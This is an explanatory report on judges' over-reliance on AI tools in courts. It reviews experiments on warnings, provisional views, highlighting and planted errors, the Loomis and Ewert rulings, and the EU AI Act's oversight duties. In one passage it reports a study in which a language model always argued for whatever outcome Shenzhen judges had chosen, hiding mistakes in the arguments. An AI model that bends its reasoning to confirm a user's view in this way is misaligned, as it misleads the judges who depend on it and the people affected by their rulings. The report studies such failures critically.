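| Find a quotation in a ruling | Search the ruling for the words | Yes |
| Correct the judge's own draft | Compare the two versions | Usually |
| Summarise a long document | Compare it with the document, looking for omissions as well as errors | Often not |
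| Answer a general legal question | Find and read the law | Often not |
| Say who should win | Decide the case | No |

Mehmood and colleagues treat summarising as one of the safer uses of AI. They are right about invented facts, since the judge can check any statement in the summary against the document. But to find out what the summary left out, the judge has to read the whole document. Worledge and colleagues cite an experiment with 206 law students in which AI highlighting in legal complaints cut working time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

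Even in the first row of the table, the quoted page can confirm that the company gave 4 December as the date of the last payment, but not that the rest of the file is consistent with that date. If another document gives an earlier date, the debt may be too old to sue over, and a reviewer who opens only the quoted page will miss this.

The evidence on over-reliance is therefore most reassuring for narrow factual tasks. There is little evidence on the general legal questions that Pakistani judges asked most often. An easy check helps only if someone does it. Searching a ruling for a quotation takes a minute or two, but the false quotations in the CorMedix opinion stayed on the docket for more than three weeks, until the defendants' lawyers pointed them out.

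## Ways to make a judge's review of AI output effective

To help judges catch more of a tool's errors, a court can change how it presents the output or what judges must do before they act on it. Each measure in the table targets a particular cause of over-reliance, so one that reduces anchoring may not help a judge who follows a score out of fear of blame.

| Measure | Cause it targets | People in the main trials | Main cost |
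| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warnings | Misplaced trust | Lay people | Judges may reject good advice |
| Provisional view first | Anchoring | Lay people | Time to read the file without the tool |
| Explanations | Misplaced trust | Lay people | Wrong advice may become more persuasive |
| Links to exact evidence | Limited attention, fluent text | Law students and judges, as part of larger packages | Building and checking the links |
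| Highlighting | Limited attention | Law students | Special software |
| Several answers side by side | Anchoring, fluent text | No known court trial | More to read |
| Display of a tool's ethnic bias | Prejudice | Lay people | Test results for each group |
| Training | Misplaced trust | Judges | Judges' time |
| Reasons for every decision | Fear of blame | No known court trial | Writing time |
| Planted errors | Limited attention | No known court trial | Staff time, and the risk that an error escapes |

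The only judges in the table are from the JudgeGPT trial, which combined training with footnoted sources but did not measure over-reliance. Even these two measures therefore lack evidence that they reduce over-reliance among judges.

### Warnings

A warning is a few sentences about the tool's limits, placed above its score or draft. The Wisconsin Supreme Court requires such warnings with COMPAS scores. *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations* (Engel and Grgić-Hlača, 2021) tested the Wisconsin warnings on 878 American lay people with jury experience, using 50 past cases with known outcomes. According to a summary by Max Planck Law, the warnings changed participants' confidence and their estimates of the risk of reoffending, but not their decisions about bail. Participants became no better at identifying defendants who went on to reoffend. Putting the warnings in plain language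 or adding that the predictions were not very accurate made essentially no difference.

The researchers then combined strong graphical warnings with feedback and payment for correct answers. People followed the advice less, but this was because they became more likely to reject advice that was closer to the truth.

A general warning doesn't identify which outputs are wrong, so it can only encourage doubt about all of them. If a tool is right in 90% of cases, correct outputs are nine times as common as wrong ones. If the warning then leads judges to reject an extra 1% of the correct outputs, they must also catch more than an extra 9% of the wrong ones for it to do any good. If the tool is right in only 70% of cases, they need to catch more than about an extra 2.3%. General scepticism is therefore most useful where the tool is least accurate. A court that has tested its tool could indicate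 which scores to doubt, and in which direction, by warning, for example, that women with a score of 4 reoffend less often than men with the same score.

### A provisional view before the output

To reduce anchoring, a court can hide an AI tool's score or draft until the judge has recorded a provisional decision and the main reason for it. The judge then sees the output and may change the decision, and the software keeps both versions.

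*Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper about AI models that audit software, cites research in which deciding before seeing the AI's output reduced over-reliance. But in the Spanish mock criminal trials, most of this protection disappeared once participants saw the AI's wrong assessment and could revise their answers.

In 2021, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues compared showing people a risk prediction before and after they made their own. They asked 531 lay people to predict rearrests from profiles based on Pennsylvania sentencing records, as *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes. They concluded that the two orders gave similar results. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) questions this conclusion because the best results an ideally rational person could have achieved differed between the two orders. People may therefore have used the tool better under one order than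 the other, even though their results were similar.

Deciding before seeing a program's advice can also reduce the effect of good advice. In an experiment reported in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, 2019), lay people predicted whether 50 defendants would reoffend, then saw a program's predictions and could change their own. The advice had only a small effect, mainly making people more likely to predict that a defendant would not reoffend. Yet the published counts imply that the program predicted correctly for 38 of the 50 defendants, or 76%, which is better than the 68% the researchers had told participants to expect.

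*Beyond AI advice* examines a different arrangement, in which the first person never sees the tool's output. If the person and the tool agree, the decision stands. If they disagree, a second person decides. In the earlier example, the judge is right in 85% of cases and the tool in 90%, and their errors are unrelated. Both are therefore right in 76.5% of cases, and they disagree in 22%. A second judge who gets 85% of the disputed cases right brings overall accuracy to 95%. For a group on which the tool is right only 70% of the time, the same method gives 90%, which is still better than one judge alone.

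These figures are too optimistic, because two judges reading the same misleading file will often make the same mistake. If the second judge is right in only 60% of the disputed cases, overall accuracy falls to 90% for the first group and 81% for the second. The second group would then be better off with one judge and no tool. The method also needs a second judge in 22% of cases for the first group and 36% for the second.

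The main drawback of forming a provisional view is that someone has to read the file without the AI tool's help. This is reasonable for a detention hearing, where the judge should read the file anyway, but poorly suited to a tool that a court bought to save reading time.

Deciding before consulting a generative assistant brings another danger. In *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman cite a study of judges in Shenzhen, China, who chose an outcome and then asked a language model to justify it. The model's arguments always supported the judge's decision, so judges could easily overlook mistakes in them. A provisional view should therefore include the judge's own reasons, or the assistant may supply reasons the judge never had.

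### Explanations and evidence a judge can check

Explaining a tool's advice does not necessarily help people notice when the reasoning is bad. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that people were more willing to accept advice that came with an explanation, but their decisions were no more accurate, according to *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026). Some of the additional advice they accepted must therefore have been wrong. Those explanations came from much older systems, but today's assistants write far more fluently, which probably makes their bad explanations harder to resist.

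The European Union's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) includes the belief that explainable AI improves human oversight in its list of "flawed assumptions", but still recommends that systems explain their decisions. Both positions can be right because an explanation's value depends on whether the reader can check it. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easier than doing the task alone.

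The form used to score Lamonte Mims left out his three-month jail sentence. An explanation generated from that form could have listed "no previous incarceration" as a reason for his score, repeating the error more convincingly. But a link to his criminal record would have let the judge see the sentence.

An AI memo used in chambers could link each factual statement to a confirmed quotation in the case file, as the Default Assistant does. Rejecting a statement should take as little effort as accepting it, since people correct fewer AI mistakes when a correction takes extra work.

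The effect of the links alone is not yet known, because the Los Angeles students had links, recommendations and a list of requirements together. A court could measure it fairly cheaply by adding known errors to closed files, removing the links from a random half, and comparing how many errors staff catch with and without links.

A judge who follows a link from the AI output to its source may miss conflicting evidence elsewhere in the file, such as a second date for the last payment on a debt. Software could reduce this problem by showing every passage it finds that mentions a payment date, though it may miss some. There may be no passage that settles a question such as whether a witness is honest.

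### Highlighting in place of summaries

Highlighting keeps the whole document in front of the reader, whereas a summary replaces it. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) compared the two in an experiment with 206 students from nine American law schools. Each student read the same three legal complaints and answered detailed questions about them. The researchers randomly assigned students to receive a one-sentence AI summary of each complaint, AI highlighting, both, or neither.

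The highlighting was a by-product of the model that wrote the summaries. Words that had influenced the summary more were shaded a darker blue. Students with highlighting alone took just under 16 minutes on average, 30% less than students without AI, who took just over 22. The summary alone saved no time. Students who had both were faster than those without AI, but seemed to be slower than those with highlighting alone.

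Average accuracy was between 85% and 88% in all four groups. The researchers' test could rule out only a difference of about 7 percentage points or more between the best and worst groups, so a smaller loss of accuracy is possible. The AI output also had no detectable effect on students' opinions about whether the plaintiff should win, or on whether they scrolled to the end of the complaint.

It is unclear why highlighting helped. Students with highlighting did no better than those without it on questions whose answers were highlighted, so it did not simply point them to the right words. In a parallel study, highlighting did not draw readers' attention away from other parts of the document.

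The experiment provides little evidence about over-reliance, because students never saw poor output. The researchers used only complaints whose AI summaries two attorneys had both rated fit to publish (58 out of 100). The students also had no time limit. With worse highlighting, an important fact would be left unshaded, and a hurried clerk might skip it.

The comparison also put summaries at a disadvantage. A student could not work out in which state a company had an address for service from one sentence saying that the company had wrongly tried to collect a debt. A judge's assistant might write a two-page summary, which would answer more questions but leave more to check. Two of the four researchers worked for Thomson Reuters, which supplied the tool, although ETH Zurich funded the experiment and the agreement between them protected academic freedom.

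Nielsen and colleagues describe an earlier trial in which two legally trained employees checked AI summaries in 83 seconds with this highlighting, compared with 148 seconds without it. The employees also said they trusted the summaries more, but that isn't clearly a benefit. The highlighting showed which words had influenced a summary, and a summary can be wrong even when it draws on the right words.

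### Several answers side by side

A chatbot usually gives one answer, although the same question might produce a different one a minute later. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman illustrate the problem with an American insurance case from 2024. Federal appeals judge Kevin Newsom was considering whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping". He asked ChatGPT and Google's Bard, though their answers did not decide the case. ChatGPT's answer was yes, while Bard's was more equivocal.

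In March 2025 the three researchers asked GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, a successor to Bard, the question ten times each. GPT-4 answered "yes" eight times and leaned towards it twice. Gemini leaned towards "no" all ten times. A judge who used only one of these models could have repeated the question many times without discovering that the other gave a different answer.

One proposal is for judges to use software that sends a question to several models, shows the answers side by side, and shades similar sentences in the same colour. The software should also save the questions, answers and dates, so that others can see what the judge saw. A demonstration in ChainForge, a free program, covered most of these features but did not test them on judges. The judge would have more to read, since 30 short answers about the meaning of one phrase came to more than 1,800 words. The shading makes the answers quicker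 to compare.

Disagreement between models is a useful warning, but their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right. Three models trained mostly on text about another country's law may all give a judge that country's deadline for appeals. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman cite evidence that consistent wrong answers can make people doubt their own correct beliefs. If the models' training data share a gap, showing a judge more answers could increase over-reliance.

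### Showing a tool's ethnic bias

People may follow a tool more readily when its advice fits their prejudices. Daish and colleagues tested whether a chart of the tool's bias would make decisions fairer. They recruited 48 American lay people, half Black and half white, to decide whether to grant parole. The candidates' profiles used criminal histories from the COMPAS data, which the researchers reassigned so that Black and white candidates had equivalent records and equal rates of reoffending.

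Everyone made some decisions unaided, some with advice to grant or deny parole, and some with both the advice and a chart. The chart showed how much the tool's accuracy supposedly differed between ethnic groups and which facts contributed to the difference.

| | Unaided | With advice | With advice and bias display |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Overall accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
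| Racial gap in false positive rates | 40 points | 20 points | 17 points |
| Agreement with the advice | – | 58.9% | 56.6% |
| Usability score out of 100 | 76 | 73 | 65 |

The number of decisions could explain most or all of the fall in the racial gap. The researchers calculated a gap for each participant, ignored its direction, and averaged the results. In their unaided decisions, participants each saw only two people from each ethnic group who did not reoffend, so their false positive rate for a group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Even without any prejudice, participants who decided by tossing a coin would show an average gap of about 38 points.

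The advice stage included four such people per group, and the stage with the display included eight. If participants decided by coin toss, the average gap would shrink to about 27 points and then to 20, close to the measured gaps of 40, 20 and 17. Daish and colleagues report that a simulation found no significant effect from the different numbers of questions, but that is hard to reconcile with this arithmetic. A fairer test would give everyone the same number of decisions at each stage.

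The display did not significantly reduce automation bias, which the researchers measured as agreement with the advice, but there was little bias to reduce. The advice was right exactly half the time for every kind of candidate, so a person who ignored it would have agreed with it about 50% of the time. The actual agreement rates were only 7 to 9 percentage points higher.

Daish and colleagues also simulated both the advice and the bias charts, using random numbers for the charts. This gave them control over the experiment, but the charts contained no real information about the advice next to them. The study therefore cannot show whether an accurate chart would help anyone spot bad advice. Participants correctly identified the amount of bias in the chart 65% of the time and its direction 60%, and they found this version of the system significantly harder to use. A court that wanted a real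 chart would first need reliable test results for each ethnic group.

### Training

Training can target misplaced trust by teaching judges where a tool tends to fail. The course in the JudgeGPT trial increased use of the assistant, which is not the same as correcting misplaced trust. The *TechDispatch* also recommends training, along with enough time for review. Without that time, a judge may not be able to apply the training.

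Practice with feedback might help more than lectures. Judges could work through files from closed cases with an AI memo, decide which of its statements to accept, and then see the correct answers. In Shaw and Nave's experiment with reasoning puzzles, people rejected more of a chatbot's wrong answers when they got immediate feedback and money for being right. But in an experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, people who were told after each case whether the defendant had reoffended became no more likely to follow a program's fairly accurate advice.

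The difference may be that a puzzle has a definite answer, while a single outcome is weak evidence of whether a risk score was right. If a tool correctly gives ten people a 30% risk, about three of them will reoffend, and the estimate will look too low in those three cases. Judges' training on risk scores should therefore use results from hundreds of cases, including results for groups on which the tool does badly.

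Judges who are enthusiastic about AI may need the training most. The experiment on AI-suggested data labels, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes, also found that people with more favourable attitudes to AI corrected fewer of its mistakes. The judges who volunteer to try a new tool and then teach their colleagues to use it are likely to have such attitudes.

### Reasons for following advice

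In many systems, users must give a reason only when they override the tool. This makes agreeing easier, and it leaves a written record only of the decisions that most expose a judge to blame. Requiring reasons for following the tool's advice too would remove that difference. The judge would have to cite a fact in the file that supports the decision, since "the score was high" would only repeat the output.

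Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that people responded more to the program's advice when paid to follow it, but not when paid to be accurate, which is some indirect evidence that incentives matter. A court that counts overrides against a judge creates a similar incentive to follow the program. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, but this does not show that written reasons would reduce it in court.

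If a judge decides 40 cases in a day, overrides the tool in four of them, and needs three minutes to write a reason, giving reasons only for overrides takes 12 minutes, while giving them in every case takes two hours. A compromise is to require reasons for all overrides and for four randomly chosen cases where the judge agreed with the tool, which takes 24 minutes. The software should choose those four only after the judge has decided, or the judge will know which cases need less care.

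Judges might respond with stock phrases or let a generative assistant write their reasons. The court would have to check a sample of these reasons against the case files, which adds to the cost.

### Planted errors

Someone who checks a tool that is usually right may stop paying attention. Airports deal with a similar problem by adding images of weapons to X-ray pictures of real bags. In chambers, a supervisor could put a false quotation or a wrong date into an AI-generated memo and see whether the clerk notices.

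Planted errors would test attention directly, and the supervisor would know the right answer. But ten are too few to measure one clerk's attention precisely. If the clerk catches eight of them, the margin of error is about 25 percentage points either way. With 100 errors spread over many chambers and the same success rate, it falls to about 8 points, which is enough to compare two screen designs or to see whether attention declines over a year.

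An error planted to test reviewers could get into a ruling. In New Jersey and Mississippi, unreviewed drafts reached the public docket by accident, so a court should plant errors only in copies of closed files. But staff working on closed files would know they were being tested and might check more carefully than usual. They may also get better at finding the kinds of errors supervisors like to plant, such as invented cases, without getting any better at noticing a subtly outdated rule.

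### Why careful review can miss a data gap

Most of these measures help a judge compare the output with something else, such as the file, the law or the judge's own first opinion. When the tool's data has a gap, the judge often has nothing to compare the output with.

In the earlier example, a tool reports a 57% risk for flagged people, but only 33% of them reoffend in the new court. A judge can confirm that every answer on the form is correct and that the software added up the points properly, but nothing in the file shows that the developers' population had twice this court's base rate. The judge may know something about the defendant that justifies a lower estimate, but that would correct only one person's estimate, and the next score would be just as inflated.

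The judge is unlikely to notice the gap from experience either. Suppose the judge releases ten flagged people and learns what happened to all of them, which is more than most judges know. On average three or four will reoffend, but there is about a 20% chance that five or more will. That result would be close to what the tool predicted, so the judge would have no reason to doubt the tool.

Text tools can also make errors that a judge may miss even after checking the output carefully. An assistant may quote six rulings accurately, with working links, but omit a seventh that changed the law because it is missing from the database. A judge who opens every link will find no mistakes. Careful reading of a transcript may not expose a "didn't" that should be "did", because both versions make sense.

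To review an AI tool's output effectively, a judge needs information that the output does not contain. The court could present a risk score alongside figures for how often local people with that score reoffended and how many people like the defendant were in the tool's test. An answer to a legal question could come with the date of the database's last update and a list of the courts it covers, and a transcript could come with the recording of each passage. Someone else has to collect this information before the hearing, because a judge with a full caseload cannot.

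Provisional views could also help a court find gaps that no single judge can see. If the views judges record before seeing the score differ from it in 15% of men's cases and 35% of women's, the court has a reason to test the tool on women. The judges could be wrong instead, perhaps because they share a prejudice, and the court would need data on outcomes to find out.

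## What law and court rules require

A judge cannot know how far to trust a tool that nobody has tested. The highest courts of Wisconsin and Canada have both considered whether the law requires such testing. Wisconsin's court only warned judges that nobody had tested the tool on local people, while Canada's held that a public body had broken the law by not checking.

### A duty to warn

Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report for his sentencing included COMPAS scores, which put him at high risk on all three scales. The report cautioned that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender goes to prison. The judge still cited the scores, along with the seriousness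 of the crime and Loomis's record on supervision, when he ruled out probation. He imposed six years in prison and five years of supervision.

Loomis argued that he could not check the accuracy of a secret formula. His expert witness added that the judge did not even know whether COMPAS was comparing Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. In the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the justices upheld the sentence. They ruled that judges may consider COMPAS scores, but not to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Nor may a score be the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely in the community under supervision. Any sentencing report with COMPAS scores must warn the judge that:

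- the developer keeps secret how the tool weighs each factor
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet validated it on a Wisconsin population
- some studies have raised questions about whether it rates too many minority offenders as high risk
- such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.

A further warning explains that the scores describe groups and cannot identify a particular person as high risk.

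A judge who reads the warning about Wisconsin's population learns that the score might be wrong, but not whether it overstates or understates local risk, or by how much. So it is not surprising that the Wisconsin warnings made no difference to lay people's decisions in the experiment.

The Supreme Court of Wisconsin had conflicting evidence about COMPAS. A New York study had found its accuracy satisfactory. A 2007 review for California's prison system found no sound evidence that it predicted reoffending there, but a 2010 study found that it met the usual standard for predicting general reoffending, though not violence. The court said it was in no position to judge the science. It also said that places using such tools must be able to monitor their accuracy, but it let judges keep seeing the scores before any Wisconsin study was done. It set no deadline for that study, so the state could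 comply by printing the same warning every year.

The limits on how judges use the scores are hard to enforce. Loomis's judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and the justices accepted that the scores had only supported his other reasons. He no doubt believed this, but a judge who has seen "high risk" on a chart cannot easily know how he would have read the rest of the file without it, and an appeal court can examine only the reasons he gives.

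### A duty to check

A Canadian statute requires the Correctional Service of Canada to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that the information it uses about an offender is as accurate as possible. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), seven of the nine judges of the Supreme Court of Canada held that the service had broken this duty. It had used five tools to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending in prisoners like Jeffrey Ewert, who is Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples. The tools' developers had built and tested them on mostly non-Indigenous people. The service had long known of concerns that the tools might be culturally biased, but it kept using them without researching the question, though such research was feasible.

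The other two judges thought the statute only required accurate records, so the service had to record a prisoner's test score correctly but did not have to check whether the test worked. The majority's reading would cover both the wrong answer on Lamonte Mims's form and a correctly completed form for an unsuitable tool, while the other judges' reading would cover only the wrong answer.

Ewert's constitutional claims failed. To show discrimination, he needed evidence that the tools overestimated the risk posed by Indigenous prisoners, and there was none, partly because the service had not done the research. Under a duty to check the tools, a prisoner has to show only that the service didn't do the research, which is much easier than proving what the research would have found.

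The Supreme Court of Canada declared that the service had broken the law but did not ban the tools. At a minimum, the service had to research whether the tools worked differently for Indigenous prisoners, and it might then have to stop using them. People can also disagree about what "all reasonable steps" requires. A small county could not be expected to measure a tool's accuracy for women precisely, but it could reasonably pool its records with those of neighbouring counties.

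The ruling interprets a statute about prisons, so it does not bind courts that use risk scores. Loomis had a similar-sounding constitutional right to a sentence based on accurate information. The Wisconsin justices thought it was enough that he could see his scores, check his answers, and argue that other facts showed the scores were wrong. These steps would have helped him correct a mistake in his record, but not detect whether COMPAS was a poor fit for Wisconsin defendants.

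### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act divides responsibility between providers, which develop AI systems, and deployers, which use them. A court that buys a tool is a deployer, and a court that builds its own is usually both. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk court tools to 2 December 2027.

#### Which court tools are high-risk

The AI Act's high-risk category includes systems meant to help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts of a case. It also includes tools that law enforcement authorities use to assess the risk of reoffending. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (Osborne Clarke, 2026), a marked-up copy of the law, defines law enforcement authorities to include any public authority responsible for carrying out criminal penalties. This seems to cover a probation service such as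 the one that used OxRec.

Purely ancillary administrative tools are not high-risk if they do not affect the administration of justice in individual cases. The Act's examples include software that removes names from judgments and software for communication between staff. Transcription is harder to classify because typing up a staff meeting is clearly ancillary, but an error in a witness's testimony, such as "I didn't" for "I did", could change a verdict.

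It is also unclear whether a weighted sum counts as AI under the Act, which defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions. A points table that staff add up on paper is not machine-based. Software with fixed weights is a borderline case, because a statistical method derived the weights from data but the program only adds them up. If the Act does not cover such tools, its data rules will not apply to the kind of tool whose mismatches researchers have documented best.

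A tool on the high-risk list can be exempt from the main duties if its provider judges that it poses no significant risk, for example because it only checks work that a person has already completed. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people can over-rely on a tool meant only to support them. A judge might write a draft ruling, ask an assistant to review it, and then drop a correct argument because the assistant criticised it. The exemption does not cover reoffending scores, because it excludes systems that profile people.

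#### Representative data

The European Commission's *Article 10* requires the data used to train and test a high-risk system to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's intended purpose. Several of its rules cover problems that have caused wrong risk scores.

| What the provider must consider | Problem it could reveal |
| --- | --- |
| The place and setting where people will use the system | Data from another country or county |
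| The groups of people on whom they will use it | Too few women or members of a minority |
| What the data is supposed to measure | Arrests in place of offences |
| Whether outputs influence later inputs | A tool that changes its own data |
| Gaps in the data and how to address them | No outcomes for detained people |

For systems developed without training a model, these rules cover only the test data. They could still catch a poor match between a tool and the people it will be used on, since testing it on similar people will expose its errors whatever data its makers started with.

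The article does not define "sufficiently" representative, and the requirement depends heavily on the tool's intended purpose, which the provider defines. If a provider sells a tool for assessing Swedish prisoners, Swedish data is representative of them. A Dutch probation service that then uses the tool on suspects has departed from the provider's instructions and is itself at fault. But if the provider advertises the tool for courts throughout Europe, Swedish data alone should not be enough.

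The 2026 amendment also moved the rules on using sensitive data to find bias from Article 10 to a new Article 4a. Testing a tool by ethnic group requires data on people's ethnicity, which European data protection law normally restricts. Sex is not a restricted category, so comparing men with women is easier. Article 4a allows providers to process restricted data where they need it to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards such as limits on access and a duty to delete the data afterwards. In its 2025 proposal for the article, the Commission sought to extend this permission to deployers, which would help courts run their own tests. Even with permission, missing records can be an obstacle, as they were in New Mexico.

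#### Awareness of automation bias

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to supply a high-risk system in a form that lets the people overseeing it understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias.

Laux and Ruschemeier mainly criticise the law for placing the duty on the provider, though many causes of the bias lie in the workplace. A software company can design the screen and write the instructions, but it cannot reduce a judge's caseload from 40 hearings a day to 20 or decide whether a clerk gets into trouble for disagreeing with the tool. Article 26 requires deployers to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it does not mention automation bias. They argue that the two articles should be read together,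 so that a deployer must also deal with the causes it controls. This reading is plausible, and "support" could well include enough time to read the file, but no court has yet confirmed it.

They also worry that providers will do no more than notify judges about automation bias. A pop-up warning would be easy to add, but there is little reason to expect it to work better than Wisconsin's warnings. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act requires *effective* oversight, so a provider should have to show that its measures work. They suggest that the technical standards now being prepared should refer to the latest research on the bias, perhaps through a checklist of causes and remedies.

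A stricter duty could also harm people whom an accurate tool would have helped. The Act does not mention the opposite fault of rejecting good advice, so a provider afraid of a fine might design a tool that encourages judges to doubt all its advice.

Enforcement will be difficult because a single ruling cannot prove over-reliance. Laux and Ruschemeier expect cases to depend on expert witnesses, who could examine what the provider told users and how quickly users approved outputs. The Act also forbids regulators to interfere with judges acting in their judicial capacity. A regulator could therefore investigate a tool and its provider, but would have to be careful about asking why a particular judge accepted its output.

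Separately from the AI Act, EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if a lender then relies on it heavily. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a decision could still count as automated even where the provider and deployer had met their oversight duties under the AI Act. A decision based on a score may therefore count as automated even if a judge signed it.

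#### What a court must do

Article 26 also requires courts, as deployers, to follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system performs and, where they control the input data, make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative. A court that has reason to think the system is creating a serious risk must stop using it and tell the provider. Article 27 requires public bodies to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they start using it. The assessment covers who will be affected, what harm they might suffer and how people will oversee the system.

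None of these laws or rules expressly requires a court to test a tool on the court's own past cases. A cautious court could interpret its duty to assess possible harm as requiring such a test, since it can hardly estimate the harm from wrong scores without knowing how many to expect, but a court could also complete the assessment using the provider's figures.

### Guidelines for judges

In December 2025, UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, published non-binding guidelines on the use of AI in courts. They address both court authorities and individual judges, according to CADE's *UNESCO issues global guidelines on the use of artificial intelligence in courts*. Under the guidelines, judges should treat AI as a support for their own reasoning, and court authorities should periodically assess how judges use it, according to the law firm Marval's *UNESCO Sets Guidelines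 for AI Use in Courts*.

The advice to court authorities is more useful for detecting data gaps. Fortune (2024) reported that, under the draft guidelines, court authorities should assess a system's effects before adopting it and prefer systems whose makers disclose more about their training data. A national court system can refuse to buy a product if the company is secretive, while a single judge can do little about the secrecy.

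In England and Wales, the judiciary's October 2026 position statement forbids using AI to decide the outcome of a case or to replace a judge's assessment of the evidence. A judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work, and remains fully accountable for it. Followed strictly, this means reading the whole file to check a summary for omissions. Judges who don't do so are still responsible for errors they had no realistic chance of noticing.

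Scottish Legal News' *England* reports that, under the statement, a central steering group chaired by the lead judge for AI will assess new tools and new uses before they can go ahead, so not everything is left to the individual judge. The judiciary has also run pilots on tasks such as summarising, transcribing and building chronologies. In *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*, Rose (2026) writes that these pilots tested how reliable the tools were and how much human checking they needed. The judiciary should publish those figures because judges need them.

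Judges may use only approved tools, which must keep data in the UK, protect it to a business standard and have no web access. These conditions protect confidentiality, but Rose lists none that concerns accuracy. Turning off web access could make some answers worse, because the assistant then has to rely on its training text or on documents someone gives it. It may miss a recent change in the law unless the court supplies an up-to-date legal database.

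The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's separate *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) sets out risks and suitable uses of AI. Since its first version in 2023, it has warned that chatbots' answers about the law often draw heavily on American law. This warning is more useful than most because English judges can check for that specific mistake.

### New York's missing error rates

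New York's court system has written more rules on AI than most. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) examines ten sets of rules, policies, reports and training materials for its judges and lawyers. Williams, who works for one of the state's appeal courts, found that they repeatedly assume the existence of evidence that nobody has published. For example, lawyers must understand the "capabilities and limitations" of their tools, and training materials tell them to ask whether a tool has a known error rate. The state's bar association, which gives similar advice, concedes that independent studies and benchmarks are not available.

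Williams argues that someone relying on a tool needs to know how often it fails at a particular task, how serious the failures are and how likely a reviewer is to catch them. Suppose one assistant gets 10% of its answers wrong and reviewers catch 80% of the errors, so 2 errors get through per 100 answers. If another gets 30% wrong and reviewers catch only 40% of the errors, 18 get through. A rule requiring judges to verify the output is the same for both assistants, even though nine times as many errors get through with the second.

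In place of this evidence, the New York documents prescribe procedures such as training, checklists and human review. The courts' technology division approves tools for judges and staff, but approval means only that a product is technologically safe, not that it suits a particular task. The courts' policy rules out general-purpose AI for legal research and writing. For other uses, judges must check the output independently, and some have run their own experiments. In 2024, after an expert had used Microsoft's Copilot for a calculation, a judge in Saratoga County entered a similar question into Copilot on three computers and got three slightly different answers.

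Williams uses a Mississippi case from June 2026 to illustrate the weakness of procedure. A law firm's written policy required its lawyers to verify AI output, but one of them filed documents with invented material. He thinks the policy failed because it did not explain how much checking the tool and task required. That seems too generous to the lawyer, who could have checked whether a case existed without knowing the tool's error rate. The argument is stronger for mistakes that are hard to find, such as a ruling the tool overlooked, because a reviewer needs some basis for deciding when to stop looking.

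Some software can help check citations, but it also makes mistakes. Williams cites a test of citation checkers in which the one that caught the most errors found 83% of them, but most of the citations it flagged as errors were correct.

The Los Angeles study of debt cases shows that courts can produce evidence about how well AI tools work, at least for questions with a definite answer. It measured how often an assistant was wrong on each legal requirement and how often reviewers followed it. Williams therefore goes too far when he claims that no adequate body of evidence exists outside document searches in litigation, and that normal statistical methods do not suit generated text. But the study covers one tool on one task, so he is right that most judges have no comparable evidence for the tools and tasks in their own courts.

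The rules differ in who has to examine a tool and what they leave to the judge.

| | Who examines the tool before use | What the judge must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wisconsin, COMPAS scores | The ruling requires nobody to | Read the warnings and give independent reasons |
| European Union, from December 2027 | The provider, with a rights assessment by the court | Oversee the tool, with training and support |
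| England and Wales | A steering group chaired by a judge | Review, verify and approve every output |
| New York | The technology division, for technical safety | Check the output independently |

### Ben Green's case against relying on oversight

The policy researcher Ben Green made a more fundamental objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies from around the world and concluded that they share a false assumption, that people can do the oversight expected of them. His argument runs as follows:

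1. Governments justify using a risky algorithm by promising that a person will oversee it.
2. Evidence suggests that people are bad at noticing an algorithm's errors and often override it in the wrong cases.
3. The promise therefore does not remove the risk.
4. It does make the algorithm look acceptable, and it shifts the blame for mistakes from the agency and the developer to the person at the end of the process.

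In *Loomis*, the justices knew that nobody had validated COMPAS in Wisconsin. They allowed its use largely because a judge would weigh the scores against other information, but they gave judges no figures to use in weighing them.

Green proposes institutional oversight instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for the decision at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public, or a body accountable to it, would then review this justification and could refuse to allow the algorithm. A court that wanted to use COMPAS would first have to validate it locally and test how judges use the scores, because pointing out that the judge has the final say would not be enough.

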